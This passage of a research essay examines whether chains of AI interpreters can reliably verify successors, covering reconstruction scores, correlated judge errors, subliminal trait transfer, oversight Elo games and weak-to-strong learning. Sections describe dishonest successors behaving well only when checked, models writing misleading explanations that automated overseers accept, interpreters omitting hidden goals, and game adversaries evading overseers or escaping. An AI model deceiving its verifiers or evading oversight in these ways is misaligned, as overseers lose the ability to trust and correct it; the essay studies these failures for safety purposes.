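| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Anthropic's release | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard method, repeated | 77.8% | 96.2% |
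| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard method, repeated | 81.3% | 96.0% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 95.4% |

The new reward clearly helps, although most claims still lack support. These percentages overstate how many readings are false, because they also count claims that the text doesn't address. For example, the claim "The model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'" would count as unsupported if the text stopped before the rhyme, even if the claim described the plan perfectly. Lek and colleagues accept that their measure concerns the text and not the target's computation. They also say that Flow-NLA may still reward unsupported wording, because its reward still depends only on whether an explanation helps to recover the activation.

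Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is a problem with the test itself. Reconstruction shows that an explanation contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly. For example, friends of a very tall man can identify him by the nickname Tiny, but anyone who took it literally would be wrong about his height.

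Slava Chalnev, who developed a very similar method independently of Anthropic, reported an early example. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's explanations were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip works, "not that the descriptions are good". Simple classifiers trained directly on the activations sorted them into categories better than the interpreter did.

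### What a successor would inherit

In a chain, the previous interpreter would be a natural choice to write the warm-start summaries for the next one. The robustness study suggests that the next interpreter would inherit mistakes that vary with the text. Training in that study kept false claims of this kind, but removed the remarks about Carthage because they carried no information about the activation.

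In the company example, Interpreter 1 has a false account of how models add, which is that they carry the 1. If its summaries include this account, Interpreter 2 learns to repeat it whenever the target is adding. The account misdescribes the computation, but it is a strong sign that the target is adding, so the reconstructor can use it and Interpreter 2 can score well without correcting the mistake. If Interpreter 2 then writes the summaries for Interpreter 3, the same thing can happen again. Nobody has run this second step. Stronger models might correct some of the errors, but the score does not reward them for doing so.

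The score would also be a poor test for accepting Interpreter 2. Engineers who saw only 0.68 and 0.70 would have little reason to suspect that one interpreter had started from deliberate falsehoods. They could set a minimum score to catch interpreters whose explanations are empty or unrelated to the activation, but above that minimum, the higher-scoring interpreter might be the less truthful one.

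A separately trained reconstructor would give a better test, because it wouldn't have learned the private codes of the pair being tested. But if it had learned from the same summaries, it would also associate carrying the 1 with addition. Reusing an existing reconstructor may not be simple either. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave one feature descriptions that other methods had produced, and the scores were almost always very bad. They suspect they applied it incorrectly, and they ask other researchers for tests of these interpreters that are hard to game.

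Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The verbalizer learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which improved the reward but not the claims. Dingeto got better results by training the target model itself so that a simple classifier could read chosen facts from its activations. On a model with 160 million parameters, the classifier ranked a true claim above a false one about 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without this training. The training helped only with the chosen facts, so developers would have to know in advance which facts they wanted to check.

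Reconstruction is especially poorly suited to revealing hidden goals. The score measures how well explanations account for differences between activations, so a statement that applies equally to all of them doesn't raise it. If a goal left roughly the same trace in every activation, an interpreter could omit it with almost no loss in score. Goals that show up more in some situations than in others are easier to catch, and these autoencoders have helped auditors find one that researchers had planted. But if an interpreter doesn't mention a goal, that is only weak evidence that the goal is absent, however high the interpreter's score.

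## Which errors do successive generations share?

An automatic score can reward a false explanation, so a chain also needs a verifier that can detect the error. Suppose Interpreter 2 explains how a target model adds two numbers, and Interpreter 1 checks that explanation against its own account of how the target adds. Either or both accounts may be wrong.

| Interpreter 1 (verifier) | Interpreter 2 (successor) | What the engineers see | Result |
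|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Agreement | A true explanation passes |
| Right | Wrong | Disagreement | The engineers have a reason to look for the mistake |
| Wrong | Right | Disagreement | A true explanation fails, unless somebody investigates and finds the verifier's mistake |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Agreement | A false explanation passes |

When two interpreters agree, the engineers can't tell whether both are right or both are wrong in the same way. If they are wrong in different ways, they disagree, which gives the engineers a warning. The danger therefore depends on how many mistakes the two share as well as how many each makes. If each is wrong in 10 percent of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in only about 1 percent. If they make the same mistakes in the same 10 percent, the check catches none of them. The interpreters also agree every time, which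 looks better than the agreement of about 82 percent that the engineers would see with unrelated mistakes.

### Language models make similar mistakes

No published study appears to have measured how often an interpreter and its verifier misread the same activation. The closest evidence comes from ordinary language models that answer exam questions or judge each other's answers.

Simply counting how often two models agree is misleading, because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore use a measure called CAPA, which subtracts this effect:

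CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is the agreement that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and the maximum is 1. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement, which suits verification because only matching mistakes get past a verifier.

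The researchers had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others, relying only on the judges' own knowledge. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. A correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, so the pattern can't be fully explained by better models resembling good judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from a much smaller model in its own family as correct, compared with 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. Choosing a successor by these scores would have meant choosing the worse model, since Llama had scored 51 percent on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller model had scored 41 percent.

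Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided. Harder questions explained little of this trend. This is a correlation on multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't show why the mistakes converge.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that two models both got wrong. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, the pair gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The rate was about 2 percentage points higher when the models had the same developer, and more than 5 points higher with a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy.

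Kim and colleagues then used single models as judges, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They also underrated stronger models, whose correct answers they marked wrong whenever their own were mistaken. A verifier in a chain is normally weaker than its successor, so if Interpreter 2 corrects one of Interpreter 1's mistakes, Interpreter 1 may count the correction as an error. Developers who use its verdicts to choose among candidates would then tend to keep the one that repeats the mistake. A verifier that tests explanations by experiment, instead of comparing them with its own opinion, should be less prone to this.

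### Learning a trait from unrelated data

Generations can also share errors because one trains the next. Subliminal learning can pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to it, whereas the false summaries in the Carthage and textile-art experiments contained statements that a reader could check.

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, in an experiment that *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes. Cloud's team told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then trained a student on the rest. The student began as a copy of the same model but never saw the instruction about owls. After training, it chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers with broadly harmful behaviour also passed on that behaviour,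 even after the team filtered out numbers with negative associations.

One explanation is that the teacher's preference for owls slightly changes which numbers it tends to produce. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), a student with the same internal structure learns to produce the same numbers through an adjustment that also makes it favour owls. A student with a different structure would learn the numbers in some other way and not acquire the preference.

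Gisler and colleagues replaced the numbers with ordinary prose, which is closer to an interpreter's situation. Their teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the teacher's favorite animal. Students of a teacher that preferred dolphins still chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11 points for eagles and 2 to 3 for elephants and wolves, with no clear effect for owls. The transfer was about as strong when the teacher paraphrased insults to the animal, such as a sentence calling dolphins vicious bullies.

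If Interpreter 1 wrote the warm-start summaries for Interpreter 2, the summaries might together pass on a trait even if each one were accurate, and engineers who read them would find nothing to correct. Some traits, such as a fondness for dolphins, would be harmless in an interpreter, but a habit of approving vague explanations or leaving out signs of a hidden goal would do a great deal of harm. Nobody seems to have tested whether accurate summaries can pass on habits like these.

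### How closely related must the models be?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, which suggested that developers could prevent it by changing the base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small open models whose training histories differ in known ways. Teachers again wrote numbers. In the table, a run is successful if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. The last column gives the median percentage-point rise in the probability of naming that animal across successful runs.

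| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

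A shared starting point makes the transfer much stronger but isn't necessary for it. Closely related models lost their advantage in another version of the experiment, in which the student generated the text and learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word. There, the model with 160 million parameters passed its preference to every larger model in its family, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. This direction is worrying because a chain also trains stronger models on the output of weaker ones. However, Tang and colleagues mostly used very small models and tested only harmless preferences, and some of the strongest transfers between different models came after so much training that the student's general language ability had declined.

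The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a standard introductory instruction that told the student it was Qwen. When the test used the same instruction, the student named wolves about 50 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent before training. The rate was 20 percent when the instruction called it ChatGPT instead, and 13 percent with no instruction. The preference transferred when the researchers trained the student through adapters, the small add-ons mentioned earlier, but not when they adjusted the whole network.

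Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, likewise found that subliminal learning is typically absent when the whole network can change, but can be strong when training uses adapters or penalties that restrict how far the student can move. Tang and colleagues did see transfer in a small model whose weights were all trained, so training the whole network may not be a reliable defence. Interpreters may be fairly exposed, because some activation oracles are adapters on the target's own weights, and natural language autoencoders are trained with a penalty for drifting from the warm start.

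### Passing on a trait through grades alone

Developers might respond by letting the predecessor grade its successor but not write anything for it. A grade contains far less information than a summary, but it can still pass on a trait if developers train the successor on it.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* by Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), a neutral student model wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A judge model with a favourite animal marked one sequence as better and one as worse, and the researchers trained the student on these choices. Each choice conveyed only one bit, but the student's preference moved towards the judge's animal. In some cases it moved further in a second round, when the judge compared new sequences from the trained student. The effect was weak for pandas. The researchers calculated the choices from the judge's internal probabilities,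 which expose its bias more directly than a written verdict would.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used a more standard method, in which the student practises and the judge scores each attempt. They detected transfer of the judge's traits to the student in 17 of 48 settings. The shifts were small, often only a few percent in the relative likelihood of two animals' names, but judges that favoured rude or harsh answers could also influence what the student said. When the judge came from a different model family, Kim and Choi detected no transfer. This is the best evidence so far that a less closely related verifier would pass on fewer of its traits, although the students had fewer than two billion parameters.

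Some methods may also catch such traits without relying on the predecessor. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes identifying an acquired trait from changes in the student's adapter, without access to the training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that finds and blocks the transfer without harming task performance. Its demonstrations used animal preferences, which are much easier to define than a tendency to misread activations.

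### A close relative or a stranger?

These results put two requirements of a chain in conflict. A close relative is usually the best reader of the successor's activations because of privileged access, but it is also the most likely to share the successor's mistakes and to have passed its own mistakes on to it.

The small steps between generations make this worse, because models of similar ability tend to err on the same questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this for judges picking the better of two answers, on a scale where 1 means that two judges always err together and 0 means that their errors are unrelated. Pairs of frontier models scored above 0.4, while a frontier model paired with a small open model scored 0.07. Part of the small models' independence came from their unreliability, since they were right only about two-thirds of the time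 on a task where guessing would be right half the time.

A successor probably has more to learn from a predecessor that knows different things. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on the answers of weaker models already specialised in the task. The strong models improved more when their mistakes before training differed from the weaker model's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy.

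Developers could ease the conflict by giving the two jobs to different models. A model closely related to the target would read the target's activations and write the explanation. An unrelated model would then work out what the explanation predicts, and engineers would test the prediction by changing the activations. The target's response doesn't depend on how either model judges the explanation. But the unrelated model still has to choose a test that can expose an error in the explanation, and it may never look for one if it also judges the false explanation to be correct.

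### Several verifiers from different families

A panel of unrelated verifiers may reduce shared errors, since most of them would have to miss a mistake for it to pass, but models from different families can still err together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, on a scale where nine would mean the judges' errors were unrelated and one would mean they always erred together.

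All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been unrelated, fewer than one such case would be expected. Unanimous verdicts were right 91 percent of the time. The panel scored 72.0 percent, and its best member scored 71.8 percent. Some of these questions are ambiguous, so a model that differs from the majority isn't always making a mistake. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on a different kind of task, and most of the shortfall remained after he allowed for difficulty.

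Newer models still seem to share errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies and were right 91 to 93 percent of the time. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. Across the six frontier models in the study, errors were about as strongly correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

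Adding five small open models to the six frontier ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the panel's accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. The three models from different companies did better by themselves, at 93.3 percent. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3 percent to 68.0. Independent votes help only if they are accurate enough, and developers need some cases with known answers to tell which panel is better for a new task.

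A model's family is a poor guide to the errors it makes. In a small example from *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's errors were more like those of a Gemma model than those of a smaller Qwen model. An additional reviewer helped most when it made different mistakes, which in that study came from pairing a cautious model with a decisive one.

Weighting the votes can recover some of the loss. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), which covers 18 models from six families, reports that giving less weight to judges that behaved similarly improved on a simple majority. It also found that judges over-approved more often when they were more dependent on one another. Kohli had less success with established methods, which closed at most 11 percent of the gap between his panel and an independent one.

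Using models from different families in a chain probably helps more with inherited traits than with common misconceptions. A verifier from another company is less likely to share Interpreter 1's quirks. But the misconception that a model adds by carrying the 1 comes from school textbooks, which are presumably in every company's training data, so verifiers from seven families could all approve that explanation.

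### When the successor is dishonest

The measurements above cover models that don't try to hide their mistakes. A dishonest successor could choose false claims that the verifier is likely to miss, so a low error correlation in earlier tests would offer little protection. It could also behave well only while somebody is checking. Interpreter 1 would then correctly report that it found nothing wrong, and engineers would accept a model that gives different explanations once in use.

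Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025) found in *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* that language models could write misleading explanations that an automated overseer accepted. The paper also cites evidence that some models recognise when they are being evaluated.

A commenter on Clymer's essay pointed out that if a verifier raises an alarm, training the successor until the alarm stops may only hide the fault. The second detector that Clymer suggested would reveal a hidden fault only if it didn't have the same blind spots as the first.

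## Do errors compound as the chain grows longer?

A faulty interpreter that passes verification once can become a verifier itself, and a longer chain has more links where this can happen. Suppose the successor approved at each link has a 95 percent chance of being reliable, and failures at different links are independent. The probability that every successor is reliable is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, for ten links and about 0.36 for twenty.

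For a ten-link chain to work 95 percent of the time, each link would have to work about 99.5 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that a verifier is this reliable, developers would have to test it about 600 times without a single failure. Each test needs a candidate interpreter whose reliability they already know, so 600 tests would take a lot of work, and every new verifier would need its own set.

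The links' failures are probably related, which makes it hard to estimate how often the whole chain works. With ten links that each work 95 percent of the time, the chance that all ten work could be anywhere between 0.50 and 0.95. It is 0.95 if one shared weakness, such as the belief that models add by carrying the 1, breaks either every link or none, and 0.50 if no two links ever fail together. The 95 percent may also be too high for late links, whose reliability people can hardly measure.

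### Why not take smaller steps?

Multiplying in this way assumes that adding links doesn't change the reliability of each one. But if developers divide the same increase in capability into more links, each link should be easier to verify because the verifier is closer in capability to its successor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) works out when this helps. It models each link as a game between an overseer and a stronger adversary that tries to evade oversight, and the chain succeeds only if the overseers win every game.

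The researchers borrow the Elo rating system from chess. If *O* is the overseer's rating at catching adversaries and *A* is the adversary's rating at evading overseers, then

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*A* − *O*)/400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

These ratings measure skill at one game, and that skill depends on a model's general capability. The researchers measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They assume that skill stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once the model plays as well as possible. They tested this on a game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running count and try to be the first to say "21". The weakest models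 could hardly play, stronger ones did steadily better, and the improvement stopped once models had found the winning strategy.

Two gaps then describe a chain. The general gap, *G*, is how much more capable the final adversary is than the first overseer. The domain gap, *D*, is how much better that adversary is at evading than the first overseer is at catching. Suppose each extra point of general capability adds one point of skill on both sides, so both lines have a slope of 1. If developers cover the general gap in *n* equal steps,

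P(all steps succeed) = [1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *G* + *G*/*n*)/400))]ⁿ

The bracketed term is the chance of winning a single step. In it, *D* − *G* is the lead an adversary would have over an equally capable overseer, and *G*/*n* is what the adversary gains by being one step more capable. Taking more steps shrinks *G*/*n* but doesn't change *D* − *G*.

The table applies the formula to a general gap of 400 points.

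| Steps | Domain gap 0: one step | Domain gap 0: whole chain | Domain gap 400: one step | Domain gap 400: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.0003 |

With a domain gap of 0, an overseer would be 400 points ahead of an equally capable adversary. One big step uses up that whole lead, leaving a 50 percent chance of success. Two smaller steps use up only half the lead each, which raises the overall chance to 58 percent. Adding more steps lowers it again, because every step must succeed and even a tiny one does so only 91 percent of the time.

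With a domain gap of 400, equally capable overseers and adversaries are evenly matched. The overseer then has less than an even chance at any step, however small, and adding steps only gives it more games to win. Splitting the general gap into more steps therefore helps only if the overseer has the advantage at equal capability, and a slight advantage isn't enough. For a general gap of 400, two steps are better than one under the formula only if the overseer would beat an equally capable adversary at least 73 percent of the time. When the advantage is very large, more steps can help, up to about nine for a general gap of 1,500.

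Whether errors compound along a chain of interpreters depends on whether catching a false explanation is easier than writing one that passes. Models tend to be better at checking answers than at producing them, which would give the verifier an advantage. The obfuscated arguments problem could remove that advantage even when the verifier is as capable as the interpreter, so narrowing the capability gap between successive models would not fix it.

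### What the four games suggest

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other, fitted lines to the results, and calculated how well a chain would do. The estimates below are for a general gap of 400 points and use the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general capability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | Overseers improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
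| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly killing the others | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that a model has put into a program | Both sides improve, adversaries faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | Overseers improve, adversaries hardly do | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would be right half the time by guessing, so the figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks. Wargames has the lowest estimate of the four, even though overseers in that game gain more from general capability than adversaries do. The side that improves faster may still start too far behind to benefit.

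Backdoor Code is probably the closest to an interpreter slipping a false claim past its verifier. It has the least favourable trend, because adversaries gained more from being stronger than overseers did. But stronger adversaries gained mainly because they were better programmers, so their altered programs more often worked as intended. Overseers found working backdoors written by stronger models just as easily as those written by weaker ones.

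These estimates shouldn't be read as forecasts. The models played only single steps, and the researchers calculated the results for chains by multiplying the single-step results, assuming that links are independent. They acknowledge that dependence between real steps could make errors compound or shrink. The adversaries were prompted to deceive, and a model that became deceptive in training might behave differently.

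A gap of 400 points is also wider than any in the experiment. The largest was 274 points, between the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B (general rating 1103), and the strongest, a version of GPT-4o (1377). The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond this range. According to the researchers' blog summary, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, success falls quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. In the paper, Debate is an exception, and its success rate levels off near 50 percent.

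The games may also be too pessimistic for interpreters, because every successor in them is an adversary. If only one successor in ten were dishonest and the verifier caught half of those, the link would let through a dishonest successor 5 percent of the time, the failure rate assumed at the start of this section. Most failures in such a chain might be honest mistakes, which the games don't measure.

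A company would also need more than one chain, since each new target model may require stronger interpreters. Engels and colleagues calculate how long control would last if a single failure ended it permanently. If each chain had a 5 percent chance of failing in this way, a failure would be more likely than not by the fourteenth chain.

No later study appears to have tested several steps in a row, with the winner of one game overseeing the next. The newer debate experiments with Claude, Gemini and Qwen models also tested one step at a time.

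### More checkers at each link

Developers could make each link more reliable by using several verifiers. Christiano proposed a similar method, reliability amplification, for iterated amplification. There, many copies of an assistant work on a hard question, and one bad answer can spoil the result, so the whole system may fail often even if each copy rarely does.

The simplest version is a majority vote, although Christiano's scheme was more elaborate. If three independent checkers are each wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. In a chain of ten links, suppose the verifier at each link is right 95 percent of the time. Replacing it with a majority vote of three equally accurate, independent verifiers raises the chance that all ten links work from 60 percent to 93 percent.

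Three identical checkers are no more accurate than one, because they make the same mistakes and are still wrong 10 percent of the time. Real models fall between identical and independent. Kohli's panel of nine judges, for example, was worth only about two independent votes.

A vote can raise the error rate even if the checkers don't influence each other. Suppose three checkers vote, and one question in nine is so hard that each checker gets it wrong 90 percent of the time, while no checker gets the other eight wrong. Each checker is then wrong 10 percent of the time overall. But the majority is wrong on 97.2 percent of the hard questions, which raises the overall error rate to 10.8 percent. Voting helps when mistakes are spread thinly across many questions. A question about a hidden goal may be hard for every available checker, and then more votes would make the wrong answer look more certain.

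Developers could also require all three checkers to approve an interpreter. If each wrongly approves a bad interpreter 10 percent of the time, independent checkers would all approve it only once in a thousand cases. If each also wrongly rejects a good interpreter 10 percent of the time, the panel would reject 27 percent of good ones. This may be a reasonable tradeoff, but only if the checkers make different mistakes.

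### Do successors correct the mistakes they inherit?

So far, each link has either worked or failed, and one failure ruined the chain. But an interpreter can be wrong about some things and right about others, and its successor may correct part of what it got wrong. A simple illustration is

*e*ₖ₊₁ = *a* · *e*ₖ + *b*

Here *e*ₖ is the share of interpreter *k*'s explanations that are wrong, *a* is the fraction of that error its successor inherits, and *b* is the error each generation adds. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for a chain of interpreters, so the numbers below are invented.

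Suppose the chain starts without errors and each generation adds 2 percentage points of new error (*b* = 0.02). If successors also inherit half of the earlier error (*a* = 0.5), the error rate levels off at 4 percent, however long the chain becomes. If they inherit all of it (*a* = 1), the rate reaches 20 percent after ten links and keeps growing. If they increase it by a fifth (*a* = 1.2), more than half of the explanations are wrong after ten links. A chain with *a* below 1 can also recover from a poor start. With *a* = 0.5, an initial error rate of 20 percent falls to 4.5 percent after five links.

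Clymer hopes that successors will correct small errors before they accumulate, which would mean that *a* is well below 1. This doesn't require any generation to be perfect, which is an advantage over the multiplication at the start of this section. But *a* probably depends on the kind of mistake. Training quickly removed the remarks about Carthage from an interpreter, so *a* was close to 0 for them. When an interpreter learned from summaries that were false but related to the text, nearly all of its claims stayed false, so *a* was close to 1.

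A chain would contain both errors that later generations can correct and errors that they never notice. Suppose each generation adds 1 percent of each kind and corrects half of the correctable errors it inherits. After ten generations, the correctable errors have levelled off at about 2 percent and the unnoticed errors have reached 10 percent. After twenty, the unnoticed errors have reached 20 percent. Disagreements between generations would mostly reveal the correctable errors, so engineers who monitored them would see a low, steady figure and might conclude that the chain was correcting itself.

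*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) presents drift as a reason that alignment could be hard. Correction also has to come in time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error. If the company in the example released its model based on Interpreter 3's report, a correction by Interpreter 4 might come too late.

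### Measurements of a single generation

The nearest measurements of *a* come from experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker one. In OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a small model labelled examples, and the researchers trained a larger model from the GPT-4 family on the labels, including the wrong ones. They compared this student with the same large model trained on correct answers. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is

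PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct answers − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 70 percent, and the model trained on correct answers 80 percent, the PGR is 50 percent. In the illustration, *a* is 1 − PGR, and *b* is the PGR multiplied by the error of the model trained on correct answers. Here *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, so the student's error is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.30.

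Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 50 percent, so *a* was below 0.5. On chess puzzles, the PGR ranged from nearly zero with the smallest supervisors to above 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size. The PGR was much lower, usually about 10 percent, for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, so *a* was about 0.9. This task is the most like a verifier's because it involves judging answers. If every link behaved this way, about 35 percent of an initial error would remain after ten links, compared with 0.1 percent at *a* = 0.5.

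The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned to reproduce the wrong labels. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have improved the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct answers. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones did. The researchers suggest that pre-trained models may find it hard to learn the errors of smaller models, and in their initial experiments, results were better when the errors were harder to imitate. A regular mistake, such as always describing addition as carrying the 1, would be easy to imitate.

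The researchers also tried rewarding students for confidence in their own answers, even when these contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisors, this raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The method works if the student's own answers are already more accurate than the supervisor's. A student that makes the same mistake as its supervisor would only become more confident in it.

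Theoretical work gives some reason to expect a student model to correct part of its supervisor's errors. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves, for models that predict numerical values, that a student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount by which the two disagree. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would therefore have no guaranteed gain. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds, in a different theoretical framework, that training on weak labels does not lead to the correct answer, because the student inherits some of the supervisor's bias. In one of its experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models. These results are compatible, since a student can improve on its supervisor and still keep part of the supervisor's bias.

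Developers would have to measure *a* separately for each kind of question. Students gain less from a supervisor that resembles them, and Goel and colleagues found that the similarity between two models depends mostly on the task. A successor might therefore correct most mistakes about the theme of a text but hardly any about how a model adds. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, warns that failures can persist across successors and calls for matched comparisons between versions. Developers could test for this by teaching Interpreter 1 a known falsehood and counting how often Interpreters 2 and 3 repeat it.

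### Chains that researchers have trained

OpenAI's researchers also tested a short chain with two intermediate models between the smallest model and the largest student. The smallest model labelled chess puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled puzzles for the next, and so on. This worked better than going directly from the smallest model to the largest, especially for the larger students. The improvement was small on language tasks, and there was none on predicting people's preferences.

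The researchers attribute this to how quickly learning from a supervisor breaks down as the gap widens. In chess, students recovered much less of the gap when the supervisor was far behind, so several small steps worked better than one large one. In the other tasks, large gaps did no more harm than small ones, so splitting them helped little. As in the games of Engels and colleagues, small steps were useful only under particular conditions.

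The newest experiment of this kind goes against the chess result. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They trained only the smallest model directly, with reinforcement learning. Every other model wrote its own solutions and learned from the probability its teacher assigned to each word. In the chains, each newly trained model became the teacher of the next.

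All eight chains did slightly worse than learning directly from the smallest model. With the standard training method, the 14-billion-parameter model reached 77.7 percent accuracy when it learned directly and 76.8 percent when it learned through the full chain. Longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones. These are single runs and the differences are small, but they are all in the same direction.

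The intermediate teachers were better at mathematics than the smallest model but worse at teaching. The smallest model scored 39.8 percent, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.0 percent after learning from it. Yet the 3-billion-parameter model learned more from the smallest model than from the 1.5-billion one. Bao and colleagues suggest that each stage may pass on only part of what the original expert had learned. Better interpreters may not be better teachers either, in which case developers couldn't choose a predecessor by its test scores alone.

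This experiment shows that students can far surpass a weak teacher. But when the researchers first trained students to imitate the smallest model's written solutions, the students fell to about that model's level. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 32 percentage points, and later training did not make up the loss. The warm start of a natural language autoencoder is the same kind of imitation. If the previous interpreter wrote the summaries, its successor might start by losing some of its existing advantage over that interpreter.

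Accuracy can rise over repeated rounds of learning. In *Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), a model labelled examples without being given any correct answers, then used the labels it was most confident in as examples for the next round. In some cases, accuracy rose consistently over as many as nine rounds. This worked because the model's confident answers were more often right, and it failed when the examples were irrelevant to the task. A mistake that a model makes confidently would pass through every round.

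Training each generation on unfiltered output from the last is riskier. *Break Step* (2026) trained eight small models on their own writing. Five drifted slowly, and within three generations their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen by between a third and about 100 percent. The other three became incoherent over the same period. Two of those three produced word lists and switched languages, which a repetitiveness score did not detect because their samples still differed from one another. One of the slowly drifting models, however, levelled off and was still stable after five generations. Drift was faster when the random choices that shape a model's writing were the same in every generation, because they kept pushing the model in the same direction.

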